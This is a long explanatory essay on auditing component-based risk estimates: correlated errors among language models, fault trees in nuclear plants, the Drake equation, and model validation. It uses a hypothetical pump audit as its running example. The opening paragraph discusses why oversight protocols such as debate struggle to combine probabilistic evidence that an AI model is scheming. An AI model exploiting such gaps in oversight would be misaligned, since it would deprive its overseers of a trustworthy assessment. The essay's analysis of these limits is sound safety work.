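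The paper raises the same objection to existing methods of scalable oversight. In debate, for instance, the parts of a judgement form a deductive argument, so the conclusion holds if every step does. Evidence about scheming instead gives a probability for each part. As with the 20 checks, reliable verdicts on the parts do not determine how likely the verdicts are to all be right, and the paper concludes that current protocols have no satisfactory way to recombine them.

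The argument is conceptual. The paper does not measure how overconfident any real safety assessment has been, but it does suggest some partial remedies. Engineers who write safety cases have proposed using diagrams called Bayesian belief networks to map which pieces of evidence depend on one another. An agent could also condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can examine closely, so that reviewers have fewer results to combine. The agent could instead select the most important existing studies, but reviewers would then have to trust its selection.

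### Language models that make the same mistakes

Asking several AI systems about each line of the pump's table helps a reviewer avoid shared errors only to the extent that the systems make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one-third for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models from different companies. The pattern also appears in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

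A standard formula converts such correlations into a number of independent opinions. If N estimates are equally uncertain and the errors of every two have correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models that judged the same items, which makes them worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independence would predict fewer than one. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.51, and switching to a different family of models, a different style of prompt or a different training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

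The closest evidence to a component audit concerns Fermi estimates. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 529 Fermi questions to 15 models and collected about 2.5 million answers. Averaging 30 answers from the same model reduced its error by a median of only 1.7%. If the errors on each question had no shared bias, the reduction would have been at least 74%. Letting copies of the same model debate cut the spread of their answers by 93% but left their shared error unchanged. Mixing five different models did somewhat better than using copies of each, though no mixture beat the most accurate model in it.

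All 15 models also overestimated quantities below about two million and underestimated those above it. The experiment did not test the individual factors of a Fermi estimate, but if models make the same errors there, a product of several small factors would be too high at every step. The models were small by current standards, so the exact figures may not apply to the best systems.

Larger models still share failures. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models, including several of the leading ones at the time. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A Gaussian copula fitted to how often each pair of models failed together predicted only 2.3%. Chen notes that Gaussian copulas also underestimated how often everything in CDOs would fail at once, and proves that correlations between pairs cannot determine how often a whole group fails.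 However, 17 problems is a small number, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear wrong.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared three older models from different companies on 568 forecasting questions that had already resolved and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. This figure probably overstates how much their reasoning has in common. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models, so even forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

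In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of Claude and Gemini, the two best performers, had a correlation of only 0.12 across 62 tasks, while the errors of eight weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90. This is hard to reconcile with Kim and colleagues' finding that more accurate models share more errors, though the tasks may explain the difference. An auditor who plans to rely on several models should therefore measure how correlated their errors are on similar questions with known answers, such as the failure rates of older pumps.

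Suppose the auditor does this and finds a correlation of 0.6 between the models' errors, with each model typically off by a factor of 2 on a seal's failure rate. Averaging three models on the log scale reduces the typical error only to a factor of 1.8, and adding more models can't bring it below 1.7. Averaging one model's estimate with an equally uncertain one from warranty returns, whose errors are unrelated to the model's, reduces it to 1.6.

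## Correct components combined by the wrong rule

The pump's failure rate of 0.06 a year can be correct as an average and still give the wrong average life. Suppose half of all households have clean water and a pump failure rate of 0.03, while the other half have gritty water and a rate of 0.09. The average rate is 0.06, which implies a mean life of 1/0.06, or 16.7 years. But pumps last 33.3 years on average in clean water and 11.1 in gritty water, so the true mean is 22.2 years. The error comes from averaging the rates and then converting the result to a lifetime, instead of converting each group's rate first and then averaging the lifetimes.

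How much this matters depends on the question. Ten-year survival is 57%, close to 55%, as it was when households differed in their hours of use. But thirty-year survival is 24% instead of 17%, which could matter to someone planning to stock spare parts.

The direction of the error is predictable. If g is a convex function, meaning that its graph curves upwards, then

average of g(λ) ≥ g(average of λ)

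This is Jensen's inequality. Survival, e^(−λt), is a convex function of the rate λ, so a survival figure based on the average rate is never too high. But a figure based on the average of a different quantity can be. An auditor who converts the correct mean life of 22.2 years into a constant rate gets 0.045 a year and a ten-year survival of 64%, above the true 57%.

It also matters whether the two rates describe differences between households or uncertainty about a single rate that all households share. If households differ, a manufacturer that sells thousands of pumps can count on about 57% lasting ten years. If they share a rate that could be either 0.03 or 0.09, the expected figure is still 57%, but the actual figure will be either 74% or 41%.

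### The Fermi paradox

This second kind of doubt can completely change a conclusion. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) examines an old puzzle in astronomy. The galaxy has so many stars that even a small chance of intelligent life at each one seems to imply many civilizations, yet nobody has seen any. People often estimate the number of detectable civilizations with the Drake equation, a Fermi estimate that multiplies seven factors, such as the rate of star formation and the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins.

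Their toy example has nine factors, which multiply to give the chance that intelligent life arises at a given star. Each factor could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2 with equal probability, independently of the others, so its average is 0.1. The product of the averages is one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that gives 100 civilizations on average, and the chance of none at all is

(1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10¹¹) ≈ e^(−100) ≈ 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴

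An empty sky would then be almost impossible to explain. But when Sandberg and colleagues repeatedly drew the nine factors at random from their ranges, 21.45% of the draws produced an empty galaxy.

Both calculations use the same nine ranges, and one in a billion is the correct average of the product. But a minority of large products pull that average up. Half the products are below about 9 in 100 billion, and about a quarter are below one in 100 billion, which would give the whole galaxy less than one civilization on average. Because the factors are the same for every star, one very low factor makes civilizations rare everywhere, and the large number of stars can't make up for it.

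Sandberg and colleagues then turned to the real equation. Of the published estimates they collected, 64% were above 100 civilizations. When they drew each factor at random from the published values and multiplied the draws, 30% of the results were below one. With their own ranges for the scientific uncertainty, the average was 27 million civilizations, but the median was 0.32, and the chance of a result below one was 52%.

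These calculations treat the factors as uncorrelated. Häggström and Verendel had shown that enough correlation affects a related argument about why civilizations are rare. Sandberg and colleagues tested two possible sources of correlation, life spreading between planets and gamma-ray bursts that affect many planets together, and found only a modest effect. The width of the ranges is a bigger reason for doubt. The 52% depends mostly on how often life begins on a suitable planet, and they gave that rate a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Even with every other factor at its most optimistic published value, that uncertainty alone leaves a 41% chance of a result below one. A chemist who thought the rate was much better known could accept the method and reject the 52%. The toy example doesn't depend on any chemistry, and it shows that nine correct averages can give a very wrong probability.

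### Shortcuts in large models

Someone with the right distributions and fault tree may still not calculate the exact answer. The simplest shortcut, called the *rare event approximation*, is to add the probabilities of all the minimal cut sets. This sum put the original pump's chance of failure at 54% instead of 45%. If each part had only a one-in-1,000 chance of failing, the sum would be almost exact.

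A better shortcut is the *min cut upper bound*, which puts the probabilities of the cut sets into the formula for an OR gate. The result is exact for the original pump, whose cut sets share no parts. It is usually too high when cut sets share parts.

*Can We Trust PSA?* (Epstein and Rauzy, 2010; first published in a journal in 2005) gives an example of how inaccurate the simple sum can be. A system fails if any three of its six parts fail, and each part has a 10% chance of failing. The 20 minimal cut sets each have a probability of 0.001, so the sum is 0.02, while the exact answer is 0.01585.

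Models of nuclear reactors need two further shortcuts. They have so many cut sets that programs discard those below a probability cutoff, which understates the risk. Epstein and Rauzy imagine a program that keeps 1,000 cut sets with a probability of 10⁻⁹ each and discards a million with a probability of around 10⁻¹¹ each. The discarded sets would then carry about ten times as much risk as the ones it kept. Many programs also assume that if an accident sequence requires a safety system to work, it is certain to do so. The error is negligible if the system works 99.9% of the time, but if an earthquake cuts this to 60%, the program overestimates the probability of a sequence in which the system works by two-thirds.

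Epstein and Rauzy compared the usual method with an exact one on a real model. The exact method uses a *binary decision diagram*, which takes the parts one at a time and branches on whether each has failed. No two paths through the diagram can both occur, so their probabilities can be added. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Official Transcript of Proceedings* (2007) records Epstein presenting the results to the commission's advisers. The model covered 181 sequences of events after a Japanese plant loses outside power. The largest had 1,128 gates and 1,700 basic events. The usual method's figures were too low for 53 sequences and too high for 128. Nine of the low figures were less than half the exact value, and the two methods ranked the sequences differently.

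Epstein also described a model of an American plant in which the usual method gave almost twice the exact frequency for the largest accident sequence. The cut sets that survived the cutoff came from only the top 4 of the fault tree's 133 levels and left out 96% of its basic events. An upper limit on everything the program had discarded was larger than the exact figure for what it had kept, so nobody could be sure the discarded part was unimportant.

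Ken Canavan of the Electric Power Research Institute, which provides a widely used fault tree program, replied for the industry at the same meeting. His institute had tested models of four plants from four companies. In each model the min cut upper bound was somewhat too high, which is the safer direction, and never by the factors of ten that Epstein had described for some models. Canavan suspected that Epstein's largest errors were in sequences so rare that they hardly affected the total. When a committee member asked about this, Epstein could not remember how rare they were. Canavan blamed most of the remaining errors on analysts who broke the method's rules, for example by entering 365 as though it were a probability.

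Canavan's test was not fully independent of the shortcuts, because its reference values came from another method that also discards unlikely combinations. *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA*, an essay critical of such hybrids, says they produce "an approximation of unknown error". Both speakers also had software to defend, since Epstein sold a competing program. But they agreed on more than their tone suggests. Epstein reported one model in which many individual sequences were wrong but the total frequency of reactor core damage was so close to exact that it "might as well have been the same", a result he called fortuitous.

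A correct total is enough for a decision that depends only on the total, but an auditor may also use the model to decide which parts to check. Suppose a cut set consists of part B, with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, and part Q, with a probability of 10⁻⁵. Their joint probability is 10⁻¹⁴, so a program with a cutoff of 10⁻¹³ discards the set. If B appears nowhere else, the program will assign it zero importance. But if B were certain to fail, the system would fail with a probability of at least 10⁻⁵. An auditor who suspects that the estimate for B is far too low couldn't tell from the ranking that the error might matter.

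Zvoncek and Nusbaumer (2018), in *Comparison of MCUB and MCS BDD Fault Tree Solution Algorithms*, found a larger error in the total calculated for the Leibstadt nuclear plant in Switzerland. They replaced the usual bound with a decision diagram built from the cut sets, and also stopped assuming that safety systems were certain to work. The calculated frequency of core damage fell by 33.5%. It fell by 43% for earthquakes, which can give many parts a high chance of failure, but by only about 5% for ordinary disturbances and leaks. Earthquakes' share of the total risk fell from 63% to 52%. The old calculation overestimated the risk, as Canavan would have expected, but by far more for some hazards than for others. A plant that divided its safety budget in proportion to the old figures would have spent too much on earthquakes.

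*Application of Binary Decision Diagram Approach for Fault Tree Quantification* (Boufenar and Merrouche, 2025) describes the cut-set technique as fully sufficient in most cases, but less so as the number of likely failures increases. The technique is therefore less suitable for the pump, whose parts have a 10% to 26% chance of failing within ten years. However, the pump is small enough for an exact calculation.

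### When the timing of failures matters

An exact calculation can still use the wrong rule. An ordinary AND gate represents only whether both parts have failed by the end of the period, not which failed first, what happened to the other afterwards, or whether anyone made a repair.

The pump with two control boards had a 6.7% chance of losing both within ten years, because each board fails at 0.03 a year. Suppose the two boards share the electrical load. While both work, each carries half and fails at 0.03 a year, the rate given in the table. When one fails, the other carries the full load and its rate doubles to 0.06.

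The first failure therefore comes at a rate of 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.06 a year, and after it the second also comes at 0.06. This is the same as a single stream of failures at a constant 0.06 a year, or 0.6 expected failures in ten years, and the pump keeps control as long as no more than one has happened. The probability of that is

e^(−0.6) + 0.6 · e^(−0.6) = 0.878

The chance of losing both boards is 12.2%, nearly twice what the independent rates imply. With the seal and bearing included, ten-year survival is 65% instead of 69%. If the extra load multiplied the surviving board's failure rate by ten, and the boards were very reliable to begin with, the pair would fail about ten times as often as the AND gate predicts.

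More accurate testing of single boards would not fix this. An engineer who tested one board at full load would correctly measure a rate of 0.06. Using that rate for both boards in the AND gate gives a 20% chance of losing the pair, which is too high because each board runs at half load until the other fails. An ordinary AND gate gives the wrong answer with either the half-load or the full-load rate.

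Other arrangements make the pair safer than the gate predicts. A spare board may not age if it stays switched off until the first one fails. An owner might also replace a failed board before the second one fails. In every row of the following table, a board under its normal load fails at a rate of 0.03 a year.

| Arrangement of the two boards | Chance of losing both in 10 years | Pump survival |
|---|---|---|
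| Shared load, the survivor's rate doubles | 12.2% | 65% |
| Independent, no repair | 6.7% | 69% |
| Spare that doesn't age until needed | 3.7% | 71% |
| Independent, yearly inspection and replacement | 0.9% | 73% |
| Independent, failed board replaced within a month | 0.15% | 74% |

The last row applies only if the owner notices that a board has failed, but the pump still runs on one board. Without a warning light, the second row would apply to most owners. An auditor who sees a low failure probability for a redundant pair should therefore ask how anyone finds out about the first failure.

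The order of failures can matter too. Suppose a relay has to switch the spare board on. If the relay breaks before the main board fails, the pump stops when the board fails, but if the relay breaks after the switch, the pump keeps running. An ordinary fault tree has a cut set for "main board and relay both fail" and counts both orders. If the relay and the board are equally likely to fail, half of the cases it counts are harmless. Epstein and Rauzy mention the same simplification in reactor models, which treat safety systems as if they all operated at once when they probably operate in sequence. *Dynamic* fault trees add gates for spares and for the order of events, but they are harder to calculate.

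### Several teams, one reactor

Each row of the table is a reasonable reading of "the pump has two boards". Two competent analysts could agree on every failure rate and still disagree about the pump's survival because they modeled the system differently.

In the 1980s the European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, Italy, began to study this kind of disagreement by giving many teams the same problem. Poucet (1991), in *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development*, reviews four exercises on system reliability, common cause failure, human error and the modelling of accident sequences. In the second, described in *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis*, ten teams each had to identify, model and quantify the dependent failures in the system that supplies reserve cooling water at Germany's Grohnde reactor. Fifteen teams from eleven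 countries took part in the human error exercise, according to Poucet (1988) in *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability*. The organisers wanted to find out how uncertain such analyses were and eventually to agree on standard procedures.

Such an exercise can separate the effect of structure from the effect of data. If every team starts from the same description of the plant and chooses its own failure rates, the spread in their answers reflects both. If the organisers give everyone the same rates, any remaining spread must come from how the teams drew and calculated the system. If they give everyone the same fault tree instead, the remaining spread comes mostly from the data. For example, with the pump's rates fixed, the five arrangements in the table produce answers from 65% to 74%, and a team that noticed only one board would calculate 55%.

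The approach later spread to other industries. *EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses* describes a European project in which several partners analysed the same chemical plant to find out how uncertainties affected the results and the decisions based on them.

The choice of structure also affects how well the shortcuts work. Epstein told the commission's advisers that his group had looked closely at 50 or 60 models, and that the usual method's performance depended entirely on how someone had built the model. Canavan gave the example of analysts who use events with a probability of 1.0 to label parts of a tree. These events describe no real failure, but they can noticeably distort a calculation designed for rare events.

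### Checking the rule itself

The simplest check is to recalculate the total exactly. The pump with two boards has four parts, each of which either works or has failed, so there are 16 combinations. Only three leave the pump running, and their probabilities add up to 69%. A computer can do the same for the million or so combinations of a 20-part system. For larger models, an auditor can ask for an upper limit on everything the program discarded, like the one Epstein calculated for the American plant.

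However, an exact method needs a complete list of cut sets. Epstein pointed out that exact arithmetic on a shortened list gives a lower total than the crude sum does. The crude sum overstates the total for the cut sets it includes, which partly offsets the ones it leaves out. Correcting only the overstatement can therefore make the answer less accurate. Exact recalculation also doesn't test the assumed structure, so it would still give 69% even if the boards shared a load.

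An auditor can reveal a wrong structure by testing a limiting case, in which one input is set to an extreme value that makes the right answer obvious. For example, if a single board can't carry the full load, the second board will fail as soon as the first does. The pair then behaves like one part with a failure rate of 0.06 per year, and has a 45% chance of failing within ten years. The ordinary AND gate still gives 6.7%, because it doesn't account for the first failure's effect on the second board. The same test works on calculations that use averages. If there is a 50% chance that one of the factors for alien life is zero, there must be at least a 50% chance that the galaxy is empty. A calculation that uses only the average of each factor can't produce that answer when there are enough stars.

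One failed case is enough to reject a general rule. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's transcript, a group of developers asked Epstein, Rauzy and Nusbaumer to examine a new algorithm that was supposed to give lower and upper limits for the exact probability. Epstein worked through one of the developers' own examples and found that the exact value was above the upper limit. Rauzy then replaced one event in the example with its opposite, and the exact value fell below both limits. Epstein was surprised that nobody had previously tried to prove the algorithm correct or look for counterexamples.

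Simulation is the easiest way to handle timing. A computer follows one imaginary pump at a time. It draws a random date for the first board's failure, raises the other board's failure rate from that date, and records whether the pump is still running after ten years. With 10,000 pumps, the typical random error in the survival figure is about half a percentage point, which is small enough to tell 65% from 69%. To treat averages correctly, the program should draw a new value for each pump if a quantity varies between households, but only one value per run if the quantity is the same for all of them and merely unknown. Simulation is much less practical for very rare events. An accident that happens once in a million years would need about 100 million simulated years to appear 100 times.

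A simulation also contains only the behaviour that its author thought of, so the most demanding check is a second model by someone who hasn't seen the first. The auditor gives another engineer the confirmed failure rates and the pump's drawings, but not the AI's formula or its answer. If the engineer gets 65% and the AI got 69%, the rates can't be the reason, and the auditor can compare the two models step by step until they find the shared load. Running the AI's model in a second program would check only the calculation. Agreement between the two models is weaker evidence than disagreement, because the engineer and the AI may have learned the same textbook formula for two boards. The auditor can reduce that risk by asking the engineer to describe in words what happens after the first board fails, before writing any formula.

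## When tests of parts support a prediction about the whole

A second engineer's model can reveal that the AI combined the pump's parts wrongly, but only hardware tests can show how the real parts behave once assembled. The most informative test, running the pump in ordinary houses for ten years, would finish too late. Aerospace engineers face the same problem. No laboratory can reproduce the conditions around a space capsule entering the atmosphere at 20 times the speed of sound, and flight-testing every possible trajectory would cost too much. So they test what they can and use the results to predict how the capsule will behave in flight.

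This is a problem of *validation*, which means testing whether a model's predictions match reality closely enough for a stated purpose.

### The validation hierarchy

Engineers arrange their tests in levels, from materials to components, subsystems and the full system. A materials test might soak strips of the pump's seal rubber in water and measure how fast they harden. Testing a finished seal on a turning shaft can also reveal wear, which a strip at rest never shows. Once the motor and bearing are attached, the engineers may find that vibration loosens the seal. Only a test of the complete pump under a real sink can show that the seal drips onto the control board, or that plumbers overtighten the fittings.

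*Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues, 2014) describes these levels as a pyramid. The simple experiments at the base are cheap, numerous and well controlled, which makes them the best source of a model's numerical values. Experiments higher up are fewer and noisier, but they test several parts of the model together. Tests of the system itself are especially valuable because they can reveal something that nobody thought to model.

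The National Research Council's *Model Validation and Prediction* (2012) illustrates this with a capsule's heat shield, which slowly burns away as it protects the vehicle. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin wanted to predict how fast the shield would disappear. They tested models of turbulence, air chemistry, radiation and the shield material in separate experiments. None of these could measure the loss of a real shield in flight, so each needed a substitute quantity. For turbulence, the researchers used the flow of heat into the capsule's wall, which drives the loss.

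Engineers can only test models of how these processes affect one another at the upper levels, where data are scarce. As a result, the council says, they usually test these models less rigorously than models of single processes. Similarly, the pump's manufacturer may have tested thousands of seals and boards, but hardly any pumps in which a worn seal had time to damage a board.

### From a bolted joint to a shock test

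*On the Aggregation and Extrapolation of Uncertainty from Component to System Level*, by Urbina, Hills and Hetzler, tried to carry results up such a hierarchy quantitatively, from components to the whole system. The three work at Sandia National Laboratories, which has to assess equipment that it often can't test in full under real conditions. Their example concerns bolted joints, which absorb some of the energy when a structure vibrates.

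At the first level, the team bolted a 30-pound mass to each end of a single joint, hung this "dumbbell" from elastic cords and struck it with a hammer. They did 45 of these tests. At the second level, a cone-shaped shell stood on three legs, each with its own joint. Three shells and three bases gave nine combinations, and the team assembled and tested each one three times with a short, smooth vibration. They wanted to predict how much energy the joints in this second structure would absorb in a sudden shock.

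The method has four steps:

1. Choose 20 sets of values for the four numbers that describe a joint in the computer model, to represent the differences between real joints.
2. Run all 20 sets through models of the dumbbell, the vibration test and the shock test, and calculate the energy absorbed at 31 levels of force.
3. Fit a regression that predicts the 20 calculated shock results from the corresponding dumbbell and vibration results.
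4. Put the real dumbbell and vibration measurements into the regression, which then gives a corrected prediction for the shock.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that in the model runs, joints that absorb 10% more energy in the dumbbell absorb 6% more in the shock. If real dumbbells absorb 20% more than the model predicted, the method raises the predicted energy absorption in the shock by 12%. The model can therefore mispredict the dumbbell result and still be useful, provided that it correctly relates the dumbbell and shock results.

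Urbina and colleagues then estimated the uncertainty of the corrected prediction, accounting for the regression's imperfect fit to the measurements, its errors in reproducing the model's shock results, and the variation between units.

Urbina and colleagues had also run 27 real shock tests and kept the results out of the regression. The corrected prediction matched these results better than the original did at high forces and about equally well at low ones, though it didn't match them everywhere. At the highest forces, the real vibration results lay outside the range of all 20 model runs, and the uncertainty grew sharply. They warn that the method would overcorrect at much higher forces.

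This is a modest success on a fairly easy problem. The vibration and shock tests used the same structure and differed only in how the team shook it. The regression fitted ten components to only 20 model runs, so it could have picked up accidental patterns. The method also assumes that joints absorb energy in a similar way at every level, which the team says may be incorrect. A manufacturer that based a ten-year pump forecast on a six-week seal test would be extrapolating much further.

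### Weighting tests by relevance

Engineers call this kind of calculation a *roll-up*. In *Roll-up of validation results to a target application*, Hills developed the regression approach for sets of experiments that each test only part of the relevant physics. Earlier, in *Statistical Validation of Engineering and Scientific Models*, Trucano (2003) used the intended application to decide how much weight to give each measurement. Hamilton and Hills (2010) asked in *Relation of validation experiments to applications* whether a set of experiments adequately tests the model of the application.

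A different roll-up method gives each test a relevance score. Li and Mahadevan, in *Model Validation and Uncertainty Quantification, Volume 3*, list how strongly a test result depends on each uncertain input, and make the same list for the full system. They treat the two lists as vectors, a and b, and define relevance as the squared cosine of the angle between them:

relevance = (a · b)² / (|a|² |b|²)

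The score is 1 if the test and the system depend on the inputs in the same proportions, and 0 if they depend on entirely different inputs.

When the pump's seal was tested in water at 80 °C, hardening caused 92% of the failures and abrasion by grit caused 8%, but in a house the shares were 29% and 71%. If we take these shares as a simple measure of sensitivity (Li and Mahadevan use a more elaborate one), the 80 °C test has a relevance of only 0.20. A test at 40 °C, where the shares are 59% and 41%, has a relevance of 0.70.

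In their method, a test counts only if it is relevant and the model predicts it correctly. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the model is correct at each temperature. The hot test then counts with a probability of 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.18, and the 40 °C test with a probability of 0.63. Let θ be an unknown that affects both the tests and the house, such as how fast grit wears down rubber. If the two probabilities are independent, the combined estimate of θ is

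f(θ) = 0.11 f(θ | both tests) + 0.52 f(θ | 40 °C test) + 0.07 f(θ | 80 °C test) + 0.30 f(θ)

where f stands for a probability distribution. The last term is what the engineer believed before any test. Irrelevant tests therefore can't make the prediction look precise, because the method falls back on the engineer's original uncertainty.

The weights are less secure. Li and Mahadevan treat relevance like a probability because relevance and "non-relevance", the squared sine, add up to 1. This doesn't show that a test with a score of 0.20 has a 20% chance of being relevant, since many pairs of quantities that aren't probabilities also add up to 1. A more serious problem is that the sensitivities come from the model. If the engineer has never thought of grit, both lists contain only hardening, and the hot test gets a perfect score.

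### Reliable theory with weaker models inside it

Oliver and colleagues ask what could justify a prediction of something that nobody has measured. If a model matches past measurements, that shows only that it can predict those quantities under those conditions. Their answer depends on what the model is made of. Many physical models combine a theory that nobody doubts in the relevant setting, such as the conservation of energy, with less reliable *embedded models*, which are approximations or fitted curves that supply what the theory leaves open. In symbols,

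R(u, τ; r) = 0, with τ ≈ τₘ(u; s, θ)

R is the reliable theory, u is the state of the system, and r is the conditions that the whole system faces. R includes a quantity τ that it doesn't determine, so the engineer represents τ with an embedded model, τₘ, which has fitted values θ and its own conditions, s.

The argument depends on the difference between r and s. Suppose an engineer wants to predict how a new building will respond to a load that no building of its kind has carried. The embedded model, which is the weaker part of the engineer's model, only relates the stretching of the steel at each point to the force there. If the steel never stretches further than the laboratory samples did, and other local conditions such as temperature are also familiar, the embedded model stays within its tested range even though the prediction for the building is an extrapolation.

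This would justify a forecast for pumps in a new country, provided that the water's temperature, pressure and grit all stayed within the ranges in which the seal was tested. It would do less to justify a forecast for ten-year-old pumps, because age is also one of the seal's conditions and no seal of this design is that old. To use heat or faster running in place of age in a test, the manufacturer would need good evidence that it has the same effect on a seal.

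Oliver and colleagues also require engineers to correct known errors inside the model rather than in its output. Engineers often correct the output directly, for example by raising the predicted number of first-year seal failures by 20% to match the data. That correction gives no information about failures in year ten. Correcting the hardening rate inside the model changes both predictions, and engineers can test the correction against the first-year data.

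The corrected model then has to go through three steps. In *calibration*, the engineer fits the model's unknown values to data. In *validation*, the engineer checks that all the data, including data not used for fitting, are plausible given the model's stated uncertainty. In *predictive assessment*, the engineer checks whether the prediction depends on anything the tests did not examine. For example, if ten-year survival depends heavily on grit and every test used clean water, perfect agreement with the tests is no reason to trust the forecast.

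Oliver and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated weight on a spring, slowed by a fluid damper. In the simulation the fluid warms up and its damping changes, but the model assumes constant damping. They want to predict the top speed for a mass of 5 from position data for masses of 1 and 2. They consider three modellers who know different things.

The first analysis assumes the model is perfect except for two unknown constants. The fitted model is close to the data, but its stated uncertainty is so small that several of the measurements should have been almost impossible. Oliver and colleagues reject this model even though its errors are small, because nothing indicates how large the errors would be for a mass of 5.

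The second modeller knows that the damping model is wrong, but not why, and lets the damping vary at random to cover the errors. The data are now plausible under the model, but Oliver and colleagues still don't allow extrapolation to a heavier weight, because the unexplained error could behave differently there.

The third modeller uses the same equations as the second, but has noticed that the damper gets warm. A heavier weight should put energy into the fluid more slowly, so the temperature and the damping should vary less. The modeller can check this with the existing data by fitting the two masses separately. The standard deviation of the damping falls from 0.041 for a mass of 1 to 0.023 for a mass of 2. Oliver and colleagues therefore accept the prediction for a mass of 5, and the true top speed turns out to be well within the predicted range.

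The second and third modellers have the same fit to the data, so a reviewer couldn't tell them apart from the fit alone. Only one of them explained the error in a way that led to a testable prediction. However, the people who wrote the example also wrote the simulated truth, so they knew which explanation was right. Two masses are weak evidence for a trend, and a real engineer could easily find a plausible but wrong explanation. Oliver and colleagues acknowledge that their process may miss an unrecognised phenomenon or a mistake in the trusted theory.

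### Checking the elements or checking the predictions

The National Research Council describes two ways to evaluate a model. The *predictive* approach compares the model's output with reality, and the *logical* approach examines its elements. If the model contains every element of the system, each element is correct, and the elements are correctly coupled, then its predictions must be accurate. These conditions are nearly the same as the first four premises of a component audit. The council says the logical approach is the only option when no data on the real process exist.

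That approach can give very wide ranges. The council imagines a system that fails if any of its 15 components fails, each with a failure probability between 0.002 and 0.007. The system's failure probability then ranges from 0.03 in the best case to 0.10 in the worst. If the component probabilities are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere in their range, the council gives a 95% interval of 0.060 to 0.070, but that interval has only about a two-thirds chance of containing the true value. The correct 95% interval is about 0.055 to 0.076, which is still much narrower than the worst-case range but holds only if the component estimates don't share an error.

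The council largely agrees with Oliver and colleagues that a correction based on physics is useful for extrapolating over a wider range than one that merely fits the data. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the council's heat-shield case comes from the same research centre as Oliver's team.

The council is more doubtful that anyone can define a model's tested range. In its example, engineers time the fall of a basketball, a baseball and a bowling ball from up to 60 metres, then predict the fall of a softball from 100 metres. The height is clearly outside the tested range. The softball seems to be inside it, because its size and density lie between those of the other balls, but its surface may be smoother or rougher. The council considers it an open question how to adjust a prediction for such differences. It also objects to calling a model "validated" without stating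 which quantity the model predicts, how accurately and under what conditions. For the pump, that statement might be "predicts the share of seals that leak within five years to within 20%, in clean water below 40 °C".

In practice, engineers sometimes extrapolate with less justification than Oliver and colleagues require. In another of the council's cases, a team measured the error in a computer model of a car's suspension when the car hit a pothole. To predict the forces on a new type of vehicle, they assumed the model would have the same proportional error. When someone later drove the new vehicle over the track, the corrected prediction was considerably more accurate than the uncorrected one. Because the two vehicles had similar designs, this result supports borrowing error estimates only between similar systems.

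### A fire can't be built one mechanism at a time

All these methods assume that engineers can test parts of the system separately. Romero (2007), in *A Paradigm of Model Validation and Validated Models for Best-Estimate-Plus-Uncertainty Predictions*, describes a case where they can't. A pool of burning fuel involves combustion, turbulence, soot and radiation all at once, so an experimenter can't start with combustion alone and add the others one at a time. The usual hierarchy of tests therefore can't establish that a model of the whole fire gives the right answer for the right reasons.

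A model that passes a test on a complete fire may still fail when the fire contains an object. Air flowing past the object's surface creates a new kind of turbulence, which changes how the fuel and air mix and therefore how much heat the object receives. The object also absorbs heat, making the fire less intense. So combining an accurate model of the fire with an accurate model of the object does not guarantee accurate predictions for the object in the fire.

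Romero's solution is to test the whole system, with a representative object in the fire and conditions as close as possible to the intended use. Using many different sensors makes it less likely that the model matches by coincidence. He accepts that the results hold only near the tested conditions, and says nobody can know how near without further tests.

This objection is decisive for systems like fires but not for the pump, because an engineer can remove the seal, test it and put it back, and the seal affects the board in only a few ways. Still, Romero's *On Model Validation and Extrapolation for Best-Estimate-Plus-Uncertainty Predictions* gives a reason to test some complete pumps as well. When parts interact partly by chance, the uncertainty in the whole can be larger than the uncertainties of the separate parts imply, and only a test of the assembled system can show this.

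### Errors that cancel

A successful test of the whole doesn't show that the parts are right either. Suppose the AI's rates are 0.02 for the seal, 0.01 for the bearing and 0.03 for the board, but the true rates are 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01. Both sets add up to 0.06, so a perfect ten-year trial would confirm the forecast of 55%.

The mistake matters once conditions change. Suppose the pumps run 2,000 hours a year, and the extra use speeds up wear only in the seal and bearing. The AI's table then gives the 41% survival calculated earlier, just enough for the warranty. The true rates add up to 0.11, so only 33% of pumps survive. Because the model had passed its test, the manufacturer would offer a warranty it can't afford.

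Recording which part failed would catch this, and would serve the same purpose as Romero's extra sensors in the fire. Out of 1,000 pumps, about 58 should fail in their first year under either set of rates. According to the AI's table, the seal should cause about 19 of these failures and the board 29, but the real numbers would be about 39 and 10.

Because errors can cancel, a pass mark for the whole also doesn't determine a unique pass mark for each part. Romero considers a weapon in a fire, where the predicted temperature of its components must be within 10% of the true value. The model might meet its share of this requirement with an 18% error in the insulating foam and a 30% error in the heat flow between surfaces, or equally well with 20% and 10%. He therefore recommends measuring the error in each part and calculating its effect on the whole. An auditor uses the same method to work out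 how the ranges in the pump's table affect the overall prediction.

### Can anyone assess a climate model part by part?

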